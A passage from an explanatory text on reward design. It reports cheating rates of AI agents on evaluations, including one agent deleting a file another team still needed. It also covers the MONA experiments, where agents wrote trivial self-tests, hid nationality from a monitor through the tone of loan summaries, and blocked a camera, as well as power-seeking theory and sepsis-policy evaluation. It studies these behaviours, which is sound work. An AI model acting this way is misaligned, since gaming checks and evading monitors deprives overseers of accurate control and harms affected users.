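"Reward hacking" is a slightly loose term for these cases because, as METR points out, a model receives no reward during an evaluation. Its behaviour there is evidence of habits that earned reward in training. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates of reward hacking ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning. The difference fits METR's explanation, but it comes from a single family of models.

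Cheating can make a capability score almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR counted the runs in which Sol cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
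| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Its standard method is to count cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly, as Opus 4.8 probably could. Discarding those runs left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported cheating rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash from the same test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another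 team was still using.

A model that rarely cheats on one test may still cheat often on another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that how often a model used one kind didn't predict how often it used another. *EvalSafetyGap* also advises against pooling cheating rates from different tests, because models differ in how much of the scoring code they can inspect and evaluators differ in what they count as cheating.

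How often agents cheat can also depend on what they have seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

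## Training an agent to look only one step ahead

In the boat race, raising the discount factor γ eventually made circling the best policy, because a longer horizon included more laps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes shortening the horizon instead, by training an agent to look only one step ahead and leaving the planning to an overseer, the person or program that judges its actions. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", where "myopic" means short-sighted.

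The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps working together. For example, it might disable a sensor and later do something the sensor would have detected. If training scores the whole run, the reward for the later step also reinforces the earlier one. Designers usually fix reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which doesn't work if the overseer can't recognise the plan.

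### Where the foresight comes from

Ordinary training credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow:

ordinary credit = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA credits the action with its own reward and the overseer's approval:

MONA credit = r₁ + A₁

Here A₁ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action looks for the future, made without seeing the outcome. To train this way, a programmer can cut each recorded run into one-step runs, add the approval to each step's reward, and use a standard algorithm.

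Without the approval term, MONA would be the same as setting γ to zero. At γ = 0, the delivery robot gets no reward for a first step towards either the printer or the mail, so it has no basis for choosing between them. Under MONA, an overseer who knows that the mail round earns more reward can approve of steps towards it. The robot then learns the mail round, even though the final reward of 20 is never credited to the first step.

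Approval is a form of reward shaping, but it can change which policy is best, unlike Ng and colleagues' potential-based bonus. The aim is for the agent to learn only plans whose value the overseer can foresee.

If the approval equals the future reward the best policy would collect, MONA learns that policy, including any hacks. If it instead equals the future reward an expert would collect, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove this by showing that, at each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards.

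### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then code to solve it. A second model marks the tests for correctness but isn't asked to check whether they cover the whole problem. The code is scored by the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, with a small penalty for length. The agent is meant to write varied tests and a working program.

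After about 500 training steps, the agent under ordinary training had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The agent scored highly on its own tests but poorly on a separate set that it never saw. The MONA agent was rewarded in exactly the same way, and the mark for its tests served as approval. It earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on the separate tests.

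An example with invented numbers shows why the two methods differ. Suppose the marker gives careful tests 0.9 and trivial tests 0.8, and the agent's code then passes 70 per cent of the tests if they are careful or all of them if they are trivial. The mark for tests counts a tenth as much as the mark for code, so writing trivial tests loses 0.01 on the first step and gains 0.3 on the second. Ordinary training adds the two steps together and favours trivial tests by 0.29, while MONA counts only the first step and favours careful tests by 0.01.

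This explanation requires the marker to score careful tests at least slightly higher than trivial ones. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) interviews Lindner about the paper he co-wrote and points out that trivial tests would score just as well if only correctness counted. Lindner replies that the marking model probably has some bias towards thorough tests, as a person would. He adds that if the marks were equal, training would at least not push the agent away from its initial behaviour. The team didn't run the experiment with a marker that judged only correctness, so it is unknown how much the result depends on the marker's bias.

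### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

In the second experiment, the agent summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. It is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues made up the applications so that nationality always predicts the right answer (accept if Welsh, reject if English), while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

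The agent under ordinary training scored nearly 1, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise, even though the agent was passing on nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it described the same figures as "leaving very little disposable income". Such switches greatly reduced the agent's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality.

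The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made no difference. The agent had no incentive to hide a signal in its summaries, because the reward for the decision never counted towards the credit for the summary.

In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent under ordinary training still hid it. The monitor therefore did not drive the agent to hide nationality. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training began.

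The same task shows how approval can fail. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, had it decide on the loan, and used the resulting reward as approval, rather than judging how the summary looked. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decisions, which nationality again affected. Looking one step ahead therefore prevents this kind of hacking only if the approval doesn't depend on the later outcome.

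### Blocking a camera

The third experiment uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The run ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. Pushing in the second box increases the agent's total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, which it always does because a run lasts at most 50.

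To calculate the approval, the researchers trained another agent to push in just one box and worked out how much reward it would collect from each position. Blocking the camera gets little approval because that agent wouldn't go on to use the second box.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates for the version of this experiment that used a neural network:

| Training | Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | Pushes in one box |
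|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath took these rates from data that DeepMind had released, so they confirm the published result but do not come from an independent training run. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that blocked the camera every time, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so. This suggests that MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

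The grid is small enough that the researchers could try every horizon from 1 step to 50. With accurate approval, one step was enough to learn the task, and hacking appeared once the horizon was long enough for the agent to connect blocking the camera with the second box. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task. Lindner recalls a safe range of roughly 5 to 15 steps with these errors. Larger errors narrowed the range by raising its lower end, because the agent had to make up for them by looking further ahead itself.

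Unlike a discount factor, these horizons give no weight at all to rewards that lie beyond them.

A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, either. Lindner gives an example with two paths, where the first gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the second gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one or three steps ahead takes the first path. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path, whose total reward is −91.

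### What the overseer can't foresee

MONA prevents an agent from learning good plans as well as bad ones if the overseer can't see their value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder at first, so an overseer would probably not have approved of it.

Filan doubts that this is the best example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He thinks the drawback would be clearer for opening moves that make sense only about ten moves later. He suggests measuring it by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far the program surpasses the amateur. Lindner expects such an agent to do better than its overseer, since he often recognises a good research proposal that he couldn't have written himself.

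In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, where they thought people could still detect and fix reward hacking. Evaluators had not yet reported most of the cheating on coding tasks described above. MONA would not stop all of that cheating, because it doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. For example, agents in the programming experiment sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, which needs no preparation on an earlier step.

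The designer also has to decide how much work counts as one step. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. He thinks chatbot training is already close to MONA, since it usually relies on people's ratings of single responses. An overseer might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

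### Can the overseer be fooled in advance?

An overseer who imagines the future can also be fooled if they can predict that a result will look good but not how the agent will get it. Filan takes this argument from a 2020 post by Richard Ngo, and describes an agent that sets up a company. The overseer correctly predicts large profits but not the misconduct that will produce them, and so approves the first step. The overseer would have no reason to approve it if they foresaw neither, and would refuse if they foresaw both.

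Lindner accepts that this can happen but thinks it unlikely when a person works through the plan in their head. He worries more about prediction markets, where some traders may foresee a high reward without anyone asking whether the plan is acceptable. Lindner's first point seems right for plans that a person can follow step by step, but it is less reassuring when the agent hands work to a company or another program, whose methods the overseer can't easily picture.

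In *MONA*, a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also discuss the opposite worry, that agents will learn actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. In a reply below the post, one of them considers an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking link, so the agent would be inefficient rather than useless.

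Most real overseers would need help from a trained model, and there is little evidence on how well this works. Heath replaced the accurate approval in the camera task with a score from two simple classifiers, one predicting the intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. The best agent never hacked, but it pushed in a single box in only 11.9 per cent of runs. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that fails this often has little opportunity to hack, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

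### Long horizons and open options

Blocking the camera keeps the run going, so the agent can push in another box. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) argues that far-sighted agents generally tend to keep their options open. It claims that for most reward functions (rules that assign a reward to each state), the best policy at a high γ avoids states that close off many others.

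Suppose a robot can enter a charging dock and stay there forever, or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms and stay forever in whichever room it likes. Each place, including the corridor, pays a fixed reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Call the dock's reward a, the corridor's h and the best room's m. After multiplying both discounted returns by 1 − γ, the corridor is better when

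a < (1 − γ)h + γm

Since a is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this equals the average of the right-hand side. The average of h is 1/2 and the average of the best of three rooms is 3/4, so the chance is 1/2 + γ/4.

| γ | Corridor is best, 3 rooms | Corridor is best, 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 94.1% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 98.5% |

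The number of rooms beyond the corridor doesn't affect the choice of an agent that looks only one step ahead, unless an overseer's approval depends on that number. An agent with a discount factor γ near 1 chooses the corridor for most reward functions.

The theorem doesn't require rewards to be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the dock and the three rooms in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the highest reward is in a room, and the robot should take the corridor if γ is close enough to 1. In the theorem, "most" means that among all the ways of shuffling the same rewards between states, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

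The theorem assumes a finite environment and an agent that acts optimally. The larger set of options must also contain a copy of the smaller one, as three rooms contain a copy of one dock. Without such conditions, the tendency can fail. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as roughly how well an optimal agent starting there could do, averaged across reward functions. In one of their examples, an action leading to a state with a power of 2/3 is more likely to be optimal than one leading to a state with a power of 3/4.

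The main objection is that nobody draws a trained agent's reward at random, and training may not find the optimal policy for that reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends the comparison of power to policies that are only nearly optimal. This partly answers the objection about imperfect training, but a designer still chooses one reward, and a count over all possible rewards gives little information about that one. For example, if the reward is 1 in the dock and 0 everywhere else, the robot should enter the dock at every γ.

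The camera experiment supports the objection. The agent that supplied the approval had planned over the full 50 steps, but it received a reward of 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box, so it pushed in one box and let the run end.

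## Sepsis treatment: scoring a policy from hospital records

Researchers could run an agent many times and count how often it blocked the camera, but nobody can safely do this with an untested policy for treating seriously ill patients. An evaluator has to estimate the policy's return from the records of patients whom doctors treated using their own judgment.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* with the AI Clinician, a program that recommends drug doses for sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors often give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they still disagree about how much of each to give and when.

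### Eighteen steps and one reward

Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units. For each patient they used up to 72 hours of data from around the onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour steps, so a full record has 18 steps.

At each step, 48 variables describe the patient, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 groups of similar patients, and the group is the patient's state. An action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 possible treatments. The researchers counted how often each treatment in each state led to each next state, and calculated the best policy for the resulting model. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than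 five times, to limit the policy to treatments doctors had tried.

The reward is zero until the last step, when it is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The discount factor γ is 0.99, chosen so that late deaths count nearly as much as early ones. A survivor's score is 84.3 with a full record and 96.1 with a five-step record.

The researchers attached the outcome to the last recorded treatment step, so this discount doesn't cover the 90-day wait. If it had also applied to the 540 four-hour steps in those 90 days, the outcome would have had a weight of 0.4 per cent, and surviving would have been worth less than half a point. Leaving out the wait makes sense, since survival is worth just as much when the researchers learn of it later. But the record covers at most three days, and any treatment or complication after that can change the reward without appearing in the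 data. This makes credit assignment harder than in Skiing.

The test data didn't include survival at 90 days, so for that data the researchers used survival to the end of the hospital stay. This measure misses many deaths. In the Boston data, 11.3 per cent of patients died in hospital and 18.9 per cent died within 90 days.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Estimating a policy's return from data produced by a different policy is called off-policy evaluation. A common method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to records in which the doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. The weight of a record with T steps is

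w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses treatment a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that the doctors choose it. If G is the return of a record, the estimated value of the new policy over N records is

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_N G_N) / N

Suppose the new policy always chooses one treatment in each state, and doctors choose that treatment half the time. Each matching step doubles the record's weight, and one mismatch reduces it to zero. Over two steps, a quarter of the records match, and each counts four times to stand in for the rest. Over 18 steps, only one record in 262,144 matches, and it counts 262,144 times.

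The table shows how many of 17,083 records would match at every step if they all had the same length and each step matched independently of the others.

| Chance that doctors choose the policy's treatment at each step | 3 steps | 9 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12,454 | 6,618 | 2,564 |
| 70% | 5,859 | 689 | 28 |
| 50% | 2,135 | 33 | 0.07 |

In real records, matches at different steps aren't independent. A patient who needs no drugs at one step probably needs none at the next, so some long records do match the policy throughout, but they tend to belong to healthier patients.

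Komorowski and colleagues avoided discarding every record with a mismatch by scoring a softened policy, which follows the AI Clinician's advice 99 per cent of the time and chooses another treatment otherwise. This helps only slightly, because if the remaining 1 per cent is split evenly over the other 24 treatments, a single mismatch still makes a record count about 2,400 times less than it would with a matching treatment that doctors were equally likely to choose.

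The doctors' probabilities must also be estimated, and *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) stresses that the result depends critically on their accuracy. If every estimate is 10 per cent too low, the weight of an 18-step record is nearly seven times too large.

### How many patients really count

Suppose one record out of 17,083 matches, has a weight of 262,144, and belongs to a survivor with a return of 100. The formula then gives the policy a value of about 1,535, although no patient can score more than 100. Weighted importance sampling, the method Komorowski and colleagues used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

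V = (w₁G₁ + … + w_N G_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N)

The estimate is now 100, which is a possible value, but it is still based on one patient. Weighting makes the estimate vary much less but adds a bias that disappears only as the number of records grows.

The effective sample size shows how much evidence is left after weighting:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

A hundred records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one record has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4.

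In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used a simpler measure and counted the patients with any weight at all. They trained a similar sepsis policy on the same Boston database and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients' records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients, whose records averaged 6 steps. Three of the AI Clinician's creators, including Komorowski, co-wrote the paper.

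A model-based estimate avoids the weights. The evaluator uses the records to build a model of how patients respond to treatment, then calculates how the policy would do in the model. This estimate varies less, but it tends to be too optimistic, because a policy chosen for its high value in a model will favour treatments whose benefits the model overestimates. In one example from Gottesman and colleagues, the model-based value was about 70, although with their γ of 0.95 and an average of 13 steps, a policy that saved every patient would score only about 51.

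Doubly robust methods start from a model's prediction and use weighted records to correct its errors. Their estimates usually vary less than those from importance sampling alone, but when few records match the policy, they have little data for correcting the model. Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy appeared to beat the doctors under a weighted doubly robust estimate. When the estimate left out the model, the advantage disappeared and a policy of never treating anyone scored highest.

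### The original claim and the objections

In the test data, the AI Clinician's policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor, with patients on vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of 17 per cent. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to those the policy recommended.

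Without discounting, a policy value of 84.5 means about 8 per cent of patients die. With discounting over 14.42 steps, the average record length in the Boston data, the same value would mean about 2 per cent. Actual hospital mortality in the test data was 16.4 per cent, so changing the doses of two kinds of drug would have to prevent at least half of the deaths, which is hard to believe. *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026) notes that randomised trials comparing generous with restricted fluids found no difference in outcomes. Those trials didn't tailor doses to each patient, so they don't rule out a benefit, but they make such a large one less likely.

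Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, questioned the original results because a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models that Komorowski and colleagues had built. They argued that importance sampling can largely exclude hard cases from a policy's score. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against a policy that would have done something different.

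Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI Clinician's score has the same flaw, since its policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment.

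This reply only partly answers the objection. The AI Clinician doesn't recommend doing nothing, but its score can still come from an unusual group of patients. A treatment that doctors choose 5 per cent of the time is also too rare for this method. If doctors chose the recommended treatment at that rate at every step, three matches in a row would occur in about one in 8,000 records.

Jeter and colleagues' own reproduction is weaker evidence. They used 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, divided the records into one-hour steps, and showed one patient whose low blood pressure their agent left untreated for hours. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that a single case from a different model is little evidence about the AI Clinician.

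The lower mortality at matching doses doesn't show that the policy is better either. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their policy, for random treatment and for no treatment, and all three curves were similar. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the recommended doses were small compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so a large gap between the recommended dose and the dose given mainly identified very sick patients.

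#### State coding and unrecorded causes

The recommendations also depend on how the computer groups patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first only 26 per cent of the time. With 200 groups, agreement with the first policy fell to 14 per cent. Komorowski and colleagues instead kept the AI Clinician's policy fixed and changed the grouping used to estimate the doctors' behaviour. The lower confidence limit for the AI policy was above the upper limit for the doctors in 66.4 per cent of these tests.

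Records can also leave out the reason for a treatment. Suppose two patients have identical measurements, but one looks worse to the doctor and gets more vasopressor. If patients who look worse die more often, the drug will seem harmful in the data. Adding more records won't fix this, because the weights assume that the recorded state contains everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm this assumption.

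Doctors sometimes stop treatment because they no longer expect the patient to survive. To keep the agent from learning from these decisions, Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose vasopressors had been stopped by the end of the record and who died within the next 24 hours. However, this exclusion selects records partly by their outcome.

### Rewards before the final outcome

Jeter and colleagues wanted the agent to receive rewards during treatment, for example for keeping blood pressure normal, so that it could learn which effects the drugs have within hours. Komorowski and colleagues replied that improving such measurements can worsen survival. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) likewise warn that an agent rewarded only for blood pressure might give harmful amounts of vasopressor.

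A common intermediate measure is the SOFA score, which rises as more organs fail. Rewarding a fall in SOFA can change the recommended treatment, as in this invented example. Patients on either of two treatments start with a score of 8, and the bonus is 2 points for each point SOFA falls, without discounting.

| Treatment | Survival | Final SOFA | Survival reward alone | With SOFA bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
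| A | 85% | 2 | 70 | 82 |
| B | 88% | 6 | 76 | 80 |

With the bonus, treatment A ranks first even though more of its patients die. The designer can prevent this by following Ng and colleagues' rule from the boat race and setting the potential at the end of the record to zero. The last step then adds 2 points of reward for each remaining SOFA point. Both treatments get a total bonus of 16, so B still ranks first.

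In practice, researchers often want the bonus to affect the choice. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, built their reward from factors linked to mortality and from indicators in treatment guidelines. *A reinforcement learning-guided interpretable method for postoperative sepsis prediction* cites a fluid policy with an estimated 23.71 per cent reduction in average SOFA scores, but a doctor can't tell from that figure whether more patients would survive.

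A final score can include more than survival without rewarding blood pressure or SOFA. The randomised trial described in Critical Care Reviews' *ARISE FLUIDS* compared earlier vasopressors with more fluid, and counted each patient's days alive and out of hospital up to day 90. This is an undiscounted return with a reward of 1 for each such day. A patient who goes home after ten days and stays well scores about 80. The AI Clinician's reward is the same for that patient as for a survivor who spends all 90 days in hospital.

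### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the Boston database. They trained with γ = 0.99 but evaluated with γ = 1, giving 100 for survival and 0 for death. A policy's value is therefore the percentage of patients who survive, and the doctors scored 94.09.

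Shorter steps describe the patient more closely, but they give the policy more chances to differ from the doctors. In validation, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps. Policies with very small effective sample sizes had values close to 100. Values that high can easily occur by chance when so few patients die. Ten patients picked at random from this group would all survive more than half the time.

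Sun and Tang therefore chose policies by effective sample size as well as by value. One policy, trained and tested with four-hour steps, scored 94.92 with an effective sample size of 162. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its score ran from 92.5 to 96.7, which includes the doctors' score. Another policy scored higher, at 96.88, but its effective sample size was 2.19.

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, one evaluation had an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, and its largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. A much larger database helps little when the weights are this uneven.

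*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep a policy close to what doctors do. A language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight treatments, and a second model picks the one with the highest estimated long-term value. The second model makes two estimates and prefers treatments on which they roughly agree. The reward depends only on whether the patient survives the hospital stay, because rewarding physiological targets would require deciding in advance how to weigh them against each other.

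On 500 test patients, this policy scored 0.214 higher than the doctors on a scale from −1 to 1. But if the whole gain came from fewer deaths, mortality would have to fall from 15 per cent to about 4 per cent. Even the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.091, would mean preventing roughly a third of the deaths. A separate model-based estimate also favoured the policy, but this is only modest support, since both estimates rely on the same records and would miss the same unrecorded causes.

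A randomised trial avoids these problems because patients are assigned to the new policy at random, so the evaluator can compare outcomes directly. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes PRECISE, a trial of a machine-learning rule that uses vital signs to identify patients who may do better with a different type of fluid. An alert prompts the doctor to switch. The rule covers a single choice rather than a sequence of doses.

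The AI Clinician has moved towards bedside testing. In 2019 its creators called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* describes a later plan to run it in real time in working intensive care units, with a target of 64 participants. The pilot tests feasibility in preparation for a large randomised trial of patient outcomes. Such a trial would need about 1,800 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20 to 15 per cent.

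## Podcasts and shopping advice: outcomes known only later

A bad podcast recommendation does little harm, so a streaming service can test a new policy on real listeners, which the sepsis researchers couldn't do with patients. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be playing two months later, but it can't wait that long to find out which ones they are, because it has to choose recommendations every day and new shows keep coming out.

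Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe how Spotify began to train for the later outcome. Most recommendation systems learn from an immediate reward, such as a click. Two earlier systems that did look ahead used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9, which give effective horizons of about 2 and 10 recommendations. Maystre and colleagues considered a γ of 59/60 per day, for an effective horizon of 60 days, but chose to add up the rewards over a fixed 60 days without discounting. The reward is 1 for each day on which the user plays the recommended show. For shows that a user has never tried, the system ranks each one by

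score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of return days)

Suppose 10 per cent of users would try a comedy show and then return to it on 2 later days, while 6 per cent would try a history show and return on 6. Counting the day of the first listen, the comedy show averages 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 listening days per user and the history show averages 0.06 × 7 = 0.42. A system trained on first listens would still recommend the comedy show, because more users would try it.

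The score leaves out everything else the user plays. Maystre and colleagues chose this narrow outcome because a single recommendation has a tiny effect on two months of listening. They compare measuring that effect to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health.

An A/B test randomly assigned users to different versions of the system. Each user saw one recommendation in a banner on the home screen. Among users for whom the competing policies didn't all pick the same show, the long-term policy increased minutes spent listening to the recommended show by 81 per cent and days of listening by 32 per cent. It also produced fewer first listens, so an evaluator who judged it by those would have rejected it.

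A nine-week test changed a whole row of recommendations. In the eighth week, users of the long-term policy spent 1.7 per cent more time on podcasts of any kind, a gain that took weeks to build up. The increase suggests that the new shows didn't simply replace old ones.

### Forecasting two months from a few days

A podcast released last week has no 60-day record. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice among new shows as a bandit problem, like a gambler's choice among slot machines, except that the reward arrives two months late. The reward is the number of days a listener returns to a show in the 59 days after first playing it. For the median show, listeners returned on an average of 3.4 days.

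Their method uses each day's listening as it comes in:

1. From 200 older shows with full records, it learns how many listeners usually return on each day and how closely early listening predicts later listening.
2. It gives each new show a starting forecast based on those older shows.
3. Every day, it compares the listening so far with what it expected and adjusts the forecast for the full period.
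4. To pick a recommendation, it draws a random value from each show's range of likely outcomes and recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with an uncertain forecast therefore still gets some chances.

With a single early measurement, the adjustment is

new forecast = old forecast + k × (observed − expected), where k = C / (V + N/n)

Here C is the covariance between shows' early and final averages, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together. V is the variance of the early averages across shows, N is the variance among individual listeners, and n is the number of listeners so far.

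In an invented example, the old forecast for a new show is 3.6 days. Expected listening in the first week is 1 day, but the show averages 1.4. C is 0.12, V is 0.04 and N is 1.6. With 40 listeners, k is 1.5 and the forecast rises to 4.2 days. With 400 listeners, the early average is more reliable, so k is about 2.7 and the forecast rises to 4.7 days.

In Spotify's data, eight days of listening explained half the variation between shows' final averages, and a month explained 95 per cent, assuming enough listeners to average out individual differences.

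McDonald and colleagues compared their forecasting method with two alternatives by replaying real listening records for 200 shows over 180 simulated days. One alternative waited for the full outcome, so it had no data to learn from for the first 60 days. The other used only whether listeners came back the day after discovering a show. It performed about as well as the forecasting method for about a month, then settled on a few inferior shows and stopped improving. The forecasting method performed close to a hypothetical method that had all 60 days of data immediately.

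Waiting does even worse when the shows keep changing. In *Impatient Bandits*, a longer paper on the same method, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) replaced the oldest of 60 shows each day, so a show's full outcome arrived at about the time the show left the list. Compared with the best available choices, the forecasting method lost less than half as much reward as either alternative. But in the simulation with a fixed list, it did about as badly as waiting when the researchers removed what it had learned from older shows. Its advantage therefore depends on new shows behaving like old ones.

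Zhang and colleagues also report a two-month A/B test on Spotify that compared forecasting with the existing policy, which estimated return days only from listeners who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier. For recently released shows, forecasting led to over 50 per cent more listening in 60 days for each recommendation seen. Across all shows, it raised the number of listening days by 7 per cent, again with slightly fewer first listens. The tested version ranked shows by their forecasts without the random draws, so the test supports the forecasting but provides no evidence about the method of exploring.

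### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give a general method for estimating the effect of a decision whose outcome comes late. It combines an experiment that has only early measurements with older data that include the final outcome:

1. In the older data, fit a formula that predicts the final outcome from the early measurements.
2. Run the experiment, assigning people to two groups at random, and take the same early measurements.
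3. Use the formula to predict each person's final outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index.
4. Subtract one group's average prediction from the other's.

In symbols, if S stands for the early measurements and Y for the final outcome,

index(s) = E[Y | S = s]

estimated effect = average index in the treated group − average index in the control group

Athey and colleagues tested this on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s that had nine years of follow-up. They treated Riverside as the experiment and hid its later outcomes. The older data came from three other places and did not include who had received training. The early measurements were quarterly records of employment, earnings and welfare payments. Over the full nine years, training raised the employment rate in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points.

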